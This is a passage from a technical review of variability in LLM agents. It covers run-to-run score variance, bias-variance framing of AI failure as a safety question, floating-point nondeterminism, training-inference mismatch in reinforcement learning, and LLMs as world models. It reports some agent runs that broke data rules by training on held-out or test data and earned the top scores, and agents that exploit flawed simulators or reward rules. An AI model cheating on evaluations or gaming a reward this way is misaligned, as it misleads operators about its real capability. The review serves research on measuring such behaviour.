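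The agents did produce programs of different quality. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the limited size of the test set adds an error of about 0.0005, both much smaller than 0.0107. Within a pairing, runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The runs that used little also completed all 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computation. The correlation doesn't show that forcing an agent to compute more would help, because an agent may continue longer when its search is going well. Costs also varied, with three identical runs of Hermes in an earlier round costing $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices.

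Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data. Five trained on flights reserved for checking the program, and five computed features from the batch of flights they had to predict. These ten runs include the seven highest scores in the experiment. An operator who runs an agent many times and keeps the highest score is therefore likely to select a run that broke the rules.

With those runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. Three attempts are enough to get a better program, but far too few to rank the agents. On flights from the following year, the gain was only 0.0022. The agents' average improvement over the original program also shrank to a third on those flights, which means that much of what they had found was specific to one year's flights. Runs of the same pairing still varied more than the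 pairings differed from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.0060 against a gap of 0.0021.

These results all come from one task. The models also ran on hosted services whose software may have changed during the experiment, so the measured variation reflects the whole system a customer would use, not just the language model.

### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

An agent that fails a task in every run may be making the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) treat this as a safety question in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A capable AI system could do damage because it consistently pursues a goal that nobody intended, or because it is what they call a hot mess, a system that behaves erratically and pursues no goal.

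To tell the two apart, they split a model's error into *bias*, the error of its average behaviour, and *variance*, the scatter of single runs around that average. The split is simplest for their coding tasks, where each run passes or fails a series of tests. If the model passes a test with probability p, and a failure counts as an error of 1, the expected error is 1 − p, and

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

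Hägele and colleagues' main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the total variance divided by the total error. When each test is either passed or failed, this is the probability that a test failed in one run would be passed in an independent rerun. It is 0 for the invented agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and 0.5 for the one that solves every task half the time, although both have the same total error. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar split based on the probabilities that the model gives to each answer.

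Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family were sampled at least 30 times per question, unless the paper notes otherwise. On the multiple-choice questions, each sample also had different worked examples in its prompt, so the spread in those results combines run-to-run variation with sensitivity to the prompt.

The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning on multiple-choice questions and with the number of actions on coding tasks. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half still had a clearly higher variance share, meaning its errors were less repeatable, while accuracy was about the same in both halves.

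When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, performance improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The greater scatter in attempts that run long on their own is therefore not good evidence that thinking longer makes models erratic. Those attempts may often be long because a model that has gone wrong keeps going. Hägele and colleagues say they did not test any mechanism.

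The variance share can also rise while the total error falls. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a newer model has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. The variance share has risen from 25% to 60%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. Larger models in the Qwen3 family similarly made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, while their variance share fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

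Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently. This is their clearest result because the goal is known exactly, but the experiment is also the least like a real agent.

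From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support a narrower claim. Bias here includes ignorance, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has high bias but no hidden goal. Conversely, an agent could pursue one fixed aim by different routes and leave different tests failing each time, which would count as variance. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a badly specified objective. They worry that where the training objective itself is wrong, bias would come to dominate as models improve, which is the case that most concerns people who worry about misaligned goals.

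### What repetition can show about causes

Repeating a run measures the combined effect of everything the experimenter did not hold fixed, which may include sampling, arithmetic, tool responses and changes to a hosted model. The office tasks used simulated tools to exclude variation in tool responses. Greedy decoding removes sampling but also changes the policy, as DeepSWE's lower score with greedy decoding shows, so comparing the two temperatures doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

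The link between consistency and success is even harder to interpret. If a task has only one sensible solution and an agent nearly always finds it, its runs must agree. Easy tasks will then show both high agreement and high success, even if agreement doesn't help. Forcing an agent to be consistent may therefore not make it more successful. Greedy decoding made DeepSWE's runs agree for longer at the start, but reduced its successes by a third in one scaffold.

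Complete runs from the start can show that an early split preceded a failure, but not that it caused the failure. A more direct test would save the environment's state and the agent's history just before a choice, then continue many times from each possible action. The difference in average return between the actions estimates the difference between their action values in the performance-difference lemma.

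### Newer models and agents in use

Repeated attempts also noticeably change the scores of newer models on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 106 office workflows in real business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. No model completed more than 3.8% of the tasks in full, so the main score gives partial credit. Four models attempted the tasks three times, and counting only the best attempt at each task raised the average score by roughly 8 points.

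The score averages partial credits, so this is not pass@3 in the usual sense. The best of three noisy scores is higher on average than a single one. If the scores on a task were normally distributed, a gain of 8 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 points between attempts. Shi and colleagues reset the software before each task, so leftovers from earlier attempts should not affect the scores, but a language model graded some results, and its judgments may vary too. They do not report how many checks the agents passed in all three attempts, which would be a better measure of reliability.

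Agents in everyday use are harder to study. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident reports rarely record how often a system was used. A hundred wrongly refused refunds could come from a thousand requests or from ten million, so a count of failures does not give a failure rate. Customers' requests also differ, so two customers may get different outcomes even without run-to-run variation. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of several repeated trials, where success also requires leaving its records in the correct state and causing no side effects. They also want operators to log the system's exact configuration and how much it is used, and to retest whenever the model, prompt or tools change. An operator could run the repeated trials by replaying a sample of real requests several times in a copy of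 the system, where a wrong refund costs nothing.

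## Numerical measurements: why temperature zero is not deterministic, and what this does to training

In the repeated coding runs, agents' scores varied as much at temperature zero as with sampling, even though a greedy policy makes no random draws. Much of that variation starts with how computers add floating-point numbers.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when a program added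 them in 10,000 random orders.

A language model computes every token's score through many layers of such sums. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also uses 16 bits but covers a smaller range with more precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001. FP32 uses 32 bits and is far more precise than either.

### How other users' requests change the sum

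Rounding can make the same request give different results only if the order of addition changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that graphics processors (GPUs) spread a sum over many cores, and that the order of addition depends on how the hardware schedules them.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for language models. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but generating text with a language model doesn't require any of them.

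The *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together, changes between runs. A busy server has enough work for each core to do whole sums by itself, but on a quiet server some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. In the three-digit example, a single core working from left to right gets 1,000, while two cores, one holding the 1,000 and the other adding 4 + 4, get 1,010. Each procedure is repeatable, but users can't see or control how busy the server is, so to them the result varies at random. If an agent is nearly tied between the mug and the bottle, its choice may depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

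Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of *batch-invariant kernels*, small GPU programs that each carry out one operation and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To test them, the lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs had at most an 8% chance of matching in full. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

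The count of 80 distinct texts probably overstates how much the content varied. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

The kernels also slow generation. On a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the lab improved one component. The improved version still took 62% longer than the standard software, though the lab had made little effort to optimise the code.

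### Twelve configurations, one greedy policy

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation across these configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models in the table reason at length before they answer.

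| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 | Length in tokens, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the first figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. If 12 results have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17 points, which on this test means at least six of the 30 problems. The same model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems, so much of the larger figure is due to the first test having so few problems.

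The reasoning models' output lengths could vary far more because these models could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the others could write only 2,048. But the reasoning models also often have two leading tokens with nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, and "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token in each configuration, and the two answers diverged from that point.

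Greater precision makes such reversals rare. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged somewhere across the configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Unlike batch-invariant kernels, LayerCast lets the order of addition change, so differences are rare but still possible.

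The 12 configurations can't settle the dispute over what causes the nondeterminism, because changing the batch size or the number of GPUs changes the order in which numbers are added, whether or not the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

### Which probabilities move

Greedy decoding shows a numerical difference only when the difference changes the top token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They mixed test questions with other randomly chosen questions in batches of 2 to 16 and ran each setting 50 times in BF16, using four models and four types of processor.

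About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The first figure overstates the stability, because Fu and colleagues recorded the ten most likely tokens at each position, and most of those had almost no chance of being selected. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied far more than those near 0 or 1.

The raw scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, so the pattern comes from the softmax. When there are two candidates and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount d, the probability p of the first changes by about

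$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,d$$

With d = 0.1, a token probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points and one of 0.99 by only 0.1. The pattern was nearly the same for all the models and processors, including Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Differences in stability between models may therefore come mainly from how often their decisions are close and how long their outputs are. Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator could estimate an agent's exposure to this numerical variation from the token probabilities of a single run.

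Fu and colleagues also found that the variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches. Yuan and colleagues compared hardware configurations, while Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring requests on a single GPU, so neither result supports a general rule that large or small batches are safer.

Numerical differences probably have only a small effect on a sampling policy, because sampling noise hides a small shift in a near-tied choice, as it did with rewording. Fu and colleagues expect these differences to matter for sampled text as well, but Yuan and colleagues' sampling results fit a small effect. They averaged 16 sampled runs per AIME problem in each of six configurations, and the first model's averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16. Sampling alone could produce up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs per problem, the standard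 deviation was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this spread to limited precision, but tiny differences more likely made runs with the same seed diverge, after which the runs varied about as much as fresh samples would.

### Does determinism hide useful variation?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against the goal of deterministic inference, because a language model defines a distribution over outputs, and reducing it to one output per prompt hides uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare dangerous responses. In its experiments, single greedy runs made models look more robust to paraphrasing than they were, and missed harmful outputs that appeared in repeated samples.

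This is a good argument against judging a policy by one greedy run. DeepSWE lost a third of its successes under greedy decoding in one scaffold, which is another reason to be wary of it. The argument doesn't apply to batch-invariant kernels, because they fix the probabilities and leave the choice of token to the decoding settings. An operator can use them at temperature 1 with different seeds and get different runs. Methods that sample several solutions and take a vote would work as well as they do without these kernels.

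Numerical differences are also a poor source of variety. They can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, and even then they don't select tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. A harmful response with a probability of 1% will almost never appear in greedy runs, however much the server load varies.

*Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes three goals: identical bits, the same distribution of outputs, and the same meaning or task outcome. It ranks the second and third above the first. But the first two don't conflict, because if the software computes identical probabilities every time, the distribution of outputs is also identical. Identical arithmetic also lets an engineer replay a failed run exactly, then change one thing at a time to find the cause. It doesn't help keep the meaning or task outcome the same when someone rewords the prompt.

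Comparing ordinary and batch-invariant kernels at the same temperature, with many seeds for each, would test the objection directly. If deterministic arithmetic suppressed useful variation, the runs with batch-invariant kernels would be less diverse or less successful. Nothing in the softmax or the sampling step suggests that they would be.

### Two policies with the same weights

Numerical differences have a more serious effect during reinforcement learning. Training systems usually generate runs with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The first program's probabilities define the *inference policy* μ, which chooses the tokens, and the second's define the *training policy* π, which the update adjusts. The gap between the two policies is called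 the *training-inference mismatch*.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, distinguish two consequences of the mismatch between π and μ. First, the update is biased, because policy-gradient training assumes that π chose the tokens when μ did. Second, there is a *deployment gap*, because training improves π while users get μ.

The standard correction for the first problem weights each response y to a prompt x by the *importance ratio*:

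$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose μ takes the mug with probability 0.55 and π takes it with probability 0.50. Each run in which μ took the mug then gets a weight of 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, and each run in which it took the bottle gets 0.50/0.45, or 1.11. The mug runs now make up 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.50 of the weighted data, as they would if π had chosen.

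The ratios multiply over a long response. If π gives every token a probability 0.1% lower than μ does, the ratio for 4,000 tokens is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 0.018, so the response gets about a fiftieth of its normal weight. If the gaps are the same size but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the ratio typically stays within about 6% of 1. For an agent, the environment's replies cancel out of the ratio because neither policy generates them.

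Some gaps are much larger than 0.1%. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap, but the log probabilities of some tokens differ by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one greedy response, the inference program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most probable token was a colon and a line break.

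A few huge ratios can dominate an update, so practitioners limit them. *Truncated importance sampling* replaces any ratio above a cap with the cap, and *masked importance sampling* replaces it with zero. With a cap of 2, a ratio of 5 becomes 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both methods can work on single tokens or whole responses, and both bring back some of the bias that the ratio was meant to remove.

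### Precision as the cause

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to BF16. They generated responses with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared the probabilities from the two programs. The mismatch grew exponentially with response length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

The training test used only 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. The baseline was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against the average of several responses to the same prompt. Where the table gives two accuracies, they come from different training frameworks.

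| Method | Precision | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, token-level truncation | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, response-level masking | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with the plain ratio | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. Training in BF16 while generating in FP32 was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

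These results show that rounding error can cause a collapse, but not that a finished policy acts better in a more precise format. Before any training, Qi and colleagues' model scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32 on one benchmark with a long token limit, and the results on another were also close. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower ceiling of the stable BF16 method partly to the deployment gap, but the method's noisy updates could also lower it. Running the same trained weights through both programs would separate the two explanations.

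### Optimisation as the cause

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, diagnosed the problem differently. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and it collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low. Fixed rounding noise shouldn't depend on the size of the updates, so they concluded that large updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

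They use a surge in response length to decide when to lower the learning rate. In both models they trained, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more within a few steps, well before the collapse. The upper bound they derive on the error in the update grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times larger. Like the earlier bounds for long sequences, it describes a worst case. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. The interval is 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge.

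The schedule kept both models stable. On the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but an interval of 250 steps only delayed it. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so other training runs may need a different value.

Zhang and colleagues also tried FP16, and training collapsed much as it had in BF16. This is strong evidence against Qi and colleagues' claim that FP16 virtually eliminates the problem. Token-level truncation was the only ratio correction that prevented collapse, although it had failed in Qi and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and problems, so neither establishes a general ranking of the corrections.

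Still, the success of a lower learning rate doesn't show that mismatch is harmless. Smaller updates could simply prevent a numerical error from growing.

### Removing the mismatch altogether

The zero-mismatch study tests this more directly. Its software, VeXact, generates runs with the same model code and batch-invariant kernels as the training program, so both give each token exactly the same probability. The researchers compared VeXact with vLLM, a standard inference program, and kept the rest of the training unchanged.

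The largest experiment used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes a single update from each batch of runs, to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With vLLM, performance began to fall after step 280. The training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and the reward on separate test problems dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training and test rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534, respectively.

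GRPO gave a similar result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. GRPO needs the probabilities that the policy gave its tokens when it generated them. When vLLM generates the tokens, these probabilities can come from either vLLM or the training program. The reward collapsed to nearly zero when they came from the training program and fell to about 0.4 when they came from vLLM. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds led to the same conclusion.

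The second failure happens because the update works on the training program's version of the policy, even though vLLM's probabilities produced the runs. In a short test, 17.3% of the measured token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, for example falling after a better-than-expected result, compared with none when using VeXact.

Mismatch was therefore necessary for the collapse in these experiments, which is compatible with the learning-rate results. Mismatch may start the damage and large updates may amplify it, in which case removing either would help. Zhang and colleagues' training, where FP16 failed, has yet to be repeated with zero mismatch. If it still collapsed, mismatch could not be the whole explanation.

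Thinking Machines Lab found the same benefit from identical arithmetic in a smaller demonstration. Training collapsed without any correction but ran smoothly when the sampler and trainer computed identical probabilities. It also ran smoothly with ordinary importance weighting, so an exact match is not always necessary.

### Where the largest gaps arise

The size of a ratio depends on the model's confidence as well as on the numerical error. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. If the training policy gives a token probability p and the inference policy gives it q, the ratio k = p/q satisfies

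$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here ε is the shift in log-odds between the two programs. A shift of 1 gives a ratio of 2.37 when p is 0.2 but only 1.02 when p is 0.99. The size of the shifts hardly depended on confidence, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that raw scores vary about equally everywhere. A fixed cap of 2 on the ratio therefore acts on uncertain tokens but misses equally abnormal shifts on confident ones.

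The largest shifts appeared in *mixture-of-experts* models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token, and the error then spreads through all the later layers. Yu and colleagues also measured an ordinary model for comparison, and its shifts stayed close to zero.

Their correction, calibrated importance sampling, caps the shift instead of the ratio. This limits the ratio to 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the limit is 2.84 for a token with probability 0.2 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and three seeds.

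| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token-level truncation | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token-level masking (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated truncation | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated truncation scored highest each time, but it led the next best method by less than a point, about as much as scores varied between seeds. FP16 made little difference here, which makes sense if routing changes cause the largest errors. However, Qi and colleagues got better results with FP16 on a Qwen3-30B model. Yu and colleagues' version already solved 95% of the grade-school problems before training, so their test left little room for improvement.

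The uncorrected models also finished above their starting scores, so these averages are better evidence about accuracy than about collapse. A bad correction did far more harm than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, Qwen1.5-MoE's average fell to 8.9%, even though this cap changed about the same share of tokens as the calibrated one.

### Choosing between the corrections

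| | Truncated importance sampling | FP16 in both programs | Identical kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weight of each sample | Size of rounding errors | Order of addition and model code |
| Mismatch that remains | All of it | A smaller amount | None |
| Evidence on collapse | Prevented it in some studies, delayed it in others | Stable for Qi and colleagues, collapsed for Zhang and colleagues | Stable in both studies that tried it |
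| Main cost | About 25% more training computation in common versions | Smaller range, so very large values can overflow | Slower generation and more engineering |

Identical kernels are the fix with the best evidence, and the slowdown they cause is shrinking. The zero-mismatch researchers cite faster batch-invariant kernels in DeepSeek-V4, and a method that adds numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order so that results stay the same when the number of GPUs changes. They also found that a careful combination of token-level truncation and rejection of whole responses came close to VeXact's results. But they had VeXact as a reference, and an engineer without one has to find good thresholds by trial and error.

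All the training experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, not agents that act over many steps. They mainly measured reward and accuracy, not whether a trained policy chooses the same actions from run to run or when someone rewords the prompt. A policy trained without mismatch can still be nearly tied between two actions. If its operator serves it with ordinary kernels at temperature zero, server load can again determine which one it takes.

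## Tests of language models as world models

An agent that plans with a world model predicts where each candidate action would lead, often several steps ahead, and takes the one with the best predicted result. An agent that trains inside a world model plays whole episodes in which the model predicts what follows each action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy as it would in the real environment. Either way, the agent favours actions with good predicted results, including those that look good only because the model is wrong.

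Errors in a world model differ from errors in a policy. A policy that makes a mistake in the real environment earns less reward, so training makes the mistake rarer. But suppose a simulated kitchen gives a point for every object picked up and lets the agent pick up a mug it already holds. Training will then teach the agent to pick up the same mug repeatedly, which earns nothing in a real kitchen.

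Small random errors can mislead the agent too. Suppose ten plans each have a 60% chance of success, and the world model's estimates of those chances have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimate for the plan that looks best will be about 75% on average. This overestimate grows as the agent compares more plans.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A weaker form of exploitation is avoidable, but only within a limited horizon.

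### The simulation lemma

The performance-difference lemma compares two policies in one environment. The *simulation lemma* compares one policy in two environments, here the real one and the world model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model's expected reward is never off by more than ε_R. Let ε_T be the largest error in its next-state probabilities, measured in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states and therefore twice the total variation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the classical bound on the error in the policy's value:

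$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The transition term has a square in the denominator because one wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the run. The classical proof lets the model misplace new probability at every step until the total exceeds 1, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr correct this and get the smallest bound that always holds:

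$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

For example, suppose an agent earns one point for each step a server stays up, and the real server never fails. The world model predicts rewards perfectly but gives the server a 1% chance per step of going down for good. The L1 error is 0.02, because the probability of staying up is 0.01 too low and that of going down is 0.01 too high. With γ = 0.99, the real value is 100 and the value in the model is about 50. Lobel and Parr's bound exactly equals the difference between these values, while the classical bound is 99. Over 100 steps without discounting, the model predicts about 63 points instead of 100.

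Published versions use different norms and constants. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation, so the error in the example would be 0.01. Its constant is twice the classical one when both use the same norm, but the paper averages the error over the situations the policy meets in the model instead of assuming the worst error everywhere.

If the agent chooses its policy by optimising in the model, the possible loss doubles, because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full error and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount.

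### Every transition in a small grid

*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of six models, now old, on every transition in a five-by-five grid. An agent in the grid can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall has no effect. The 25 cells and four moves give 100 transitions.

The detailed prompt explains how each move changes the coordinates and what happens at a wall. The short prompt gives only the coordinates of two corners. Each prompt also has a version that requests the reward along with the next position.

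| Model | Detailed | Detailed, with reward | Short | Short, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13% | 12% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 7B | 40% | 32% | 28% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 84% | 82% | 58% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 96% |

Shortening the prompt removes information, so the lower scores don't measure sensitivity to wording. The short prompt doesn't specify whether an agent that walks into a wall stays put or reappears on the other side. The models mostly guessed the wall rule correctly, but they sometimes also treated legal moves from edge cells as blocked.

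Asking the model for the reward leaves the rules of movement unchanged, so it comes closer to preserving the prompt's meaning, although it adds a second task. It made almost no difference to the two largest models. Sasso and colleagues conclude that it lowers accuracy in smaller models, but with the short prompt it raised Gemini 1.0's accuracy from 58% to 75%. None of the four prompts is a paraphrase of another.

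The detailed prompt, as printed, wrongly states that coordinates are always lower than n − 1, which would exclude the top row and the right-hand column. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 still got every transition right, presumably because they relied on the other rules and on general knowledge of grids.

With the short prompt, GPT-4 has a 4% error rate, but its errors cluster at the edges. An agent that stays in the middle may therefore encounter none, while one heading for a reward in the corner must enter the area where they are concentrated. If the errors were spread evenly, only 44% of 20-move runs would be free of them.

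Sasso and colleagues also trained a conventional reinforcement learning agent inside GPT-4's simulation, and it learned the best route to a fixed reward without acting in the real grid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent was in effect training in the real grid. The researchers used the detailed prompt with rewards, on which GPT-4 made no errors, and stored its answers for reuse.

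### Simulating chance

A world model should vary when the environment does and only then. If the environment's fridge contains milk in 60% of games, a simulated fridge that always contains it gives the agent no reason to learn where else to look. In the opposite error, the model moves a mug between two looks at the same table, which could teach the agent to keep checking things that never change. Consistency is therefore a suitable goal for the 100 transitions of the grid but not for world models in general.

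In a second version of the grid, the reward appears at a random location in each run. Sasso and colleagues asked each model for 1,000 random locations at a temperature of 1.8. A uniform distribution would put about 40 in each of the 25 cells. No model came close to that, though the smaller models covered every cell.

They also tested a biased coin, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to respond with 1 at a given probability, 1,000 times for each setting.

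| Requested share of 1s | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 75% |
| 70% | 91% | 86% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% |

Both models produced the likelier answer too often, even though a temperature of 1.8 flattens the probabilities. Raising the temperature further would not fix this, because different probabilities need different temperatures. If nearly all the probability is on the two digits, the softmax formula implies that GPT-4 would need a temperature of about 4.9 to match a 60% probability but only 2.8 to match 90%. Temperatures that high would also introduce errors into transitions that should be certain.

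Newer models also have trouble sampling from probability distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with 1,000 draws each. When every draw was a separate request, as in a simulator that starts a new game each time, ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions. When a model generated all 1,000 draws in one response, the median pass rate was 7%.

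These tests require a model to follow a stated probability, which is unnecessarily hard. A designer can instead use an ordinary random number generator to decide, for example, whether the fridge contains milk, and then put the answer in the world model's prompt. This works only for chance events the designer knows about in advance. The model has to learn the frequencies of other chance events from recorded runs.

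How much a simulator's predictions vary depends partly on how it was trained. In ordinary next-token training, expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, so sampling from such a model at temperature 1 should give roughly the right variation. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching what actually happened favours a simulator that never varies. If the fridge contains milk 60% of the time, always predicting milk matches in 60% of cases, while predicting it at random 60% of the time matches in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) may have this problem, because its model reasons about several things a customer might say next but then predicts a single reply, which the reward compares with the real one.

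An agent can exploit a simulator that varies too little. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against a language model that played the customer, at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1 had a training reward that rose faster and higher, but it did worse in an evaluation across different models. The researchers conclude that it had learned phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that simulator.

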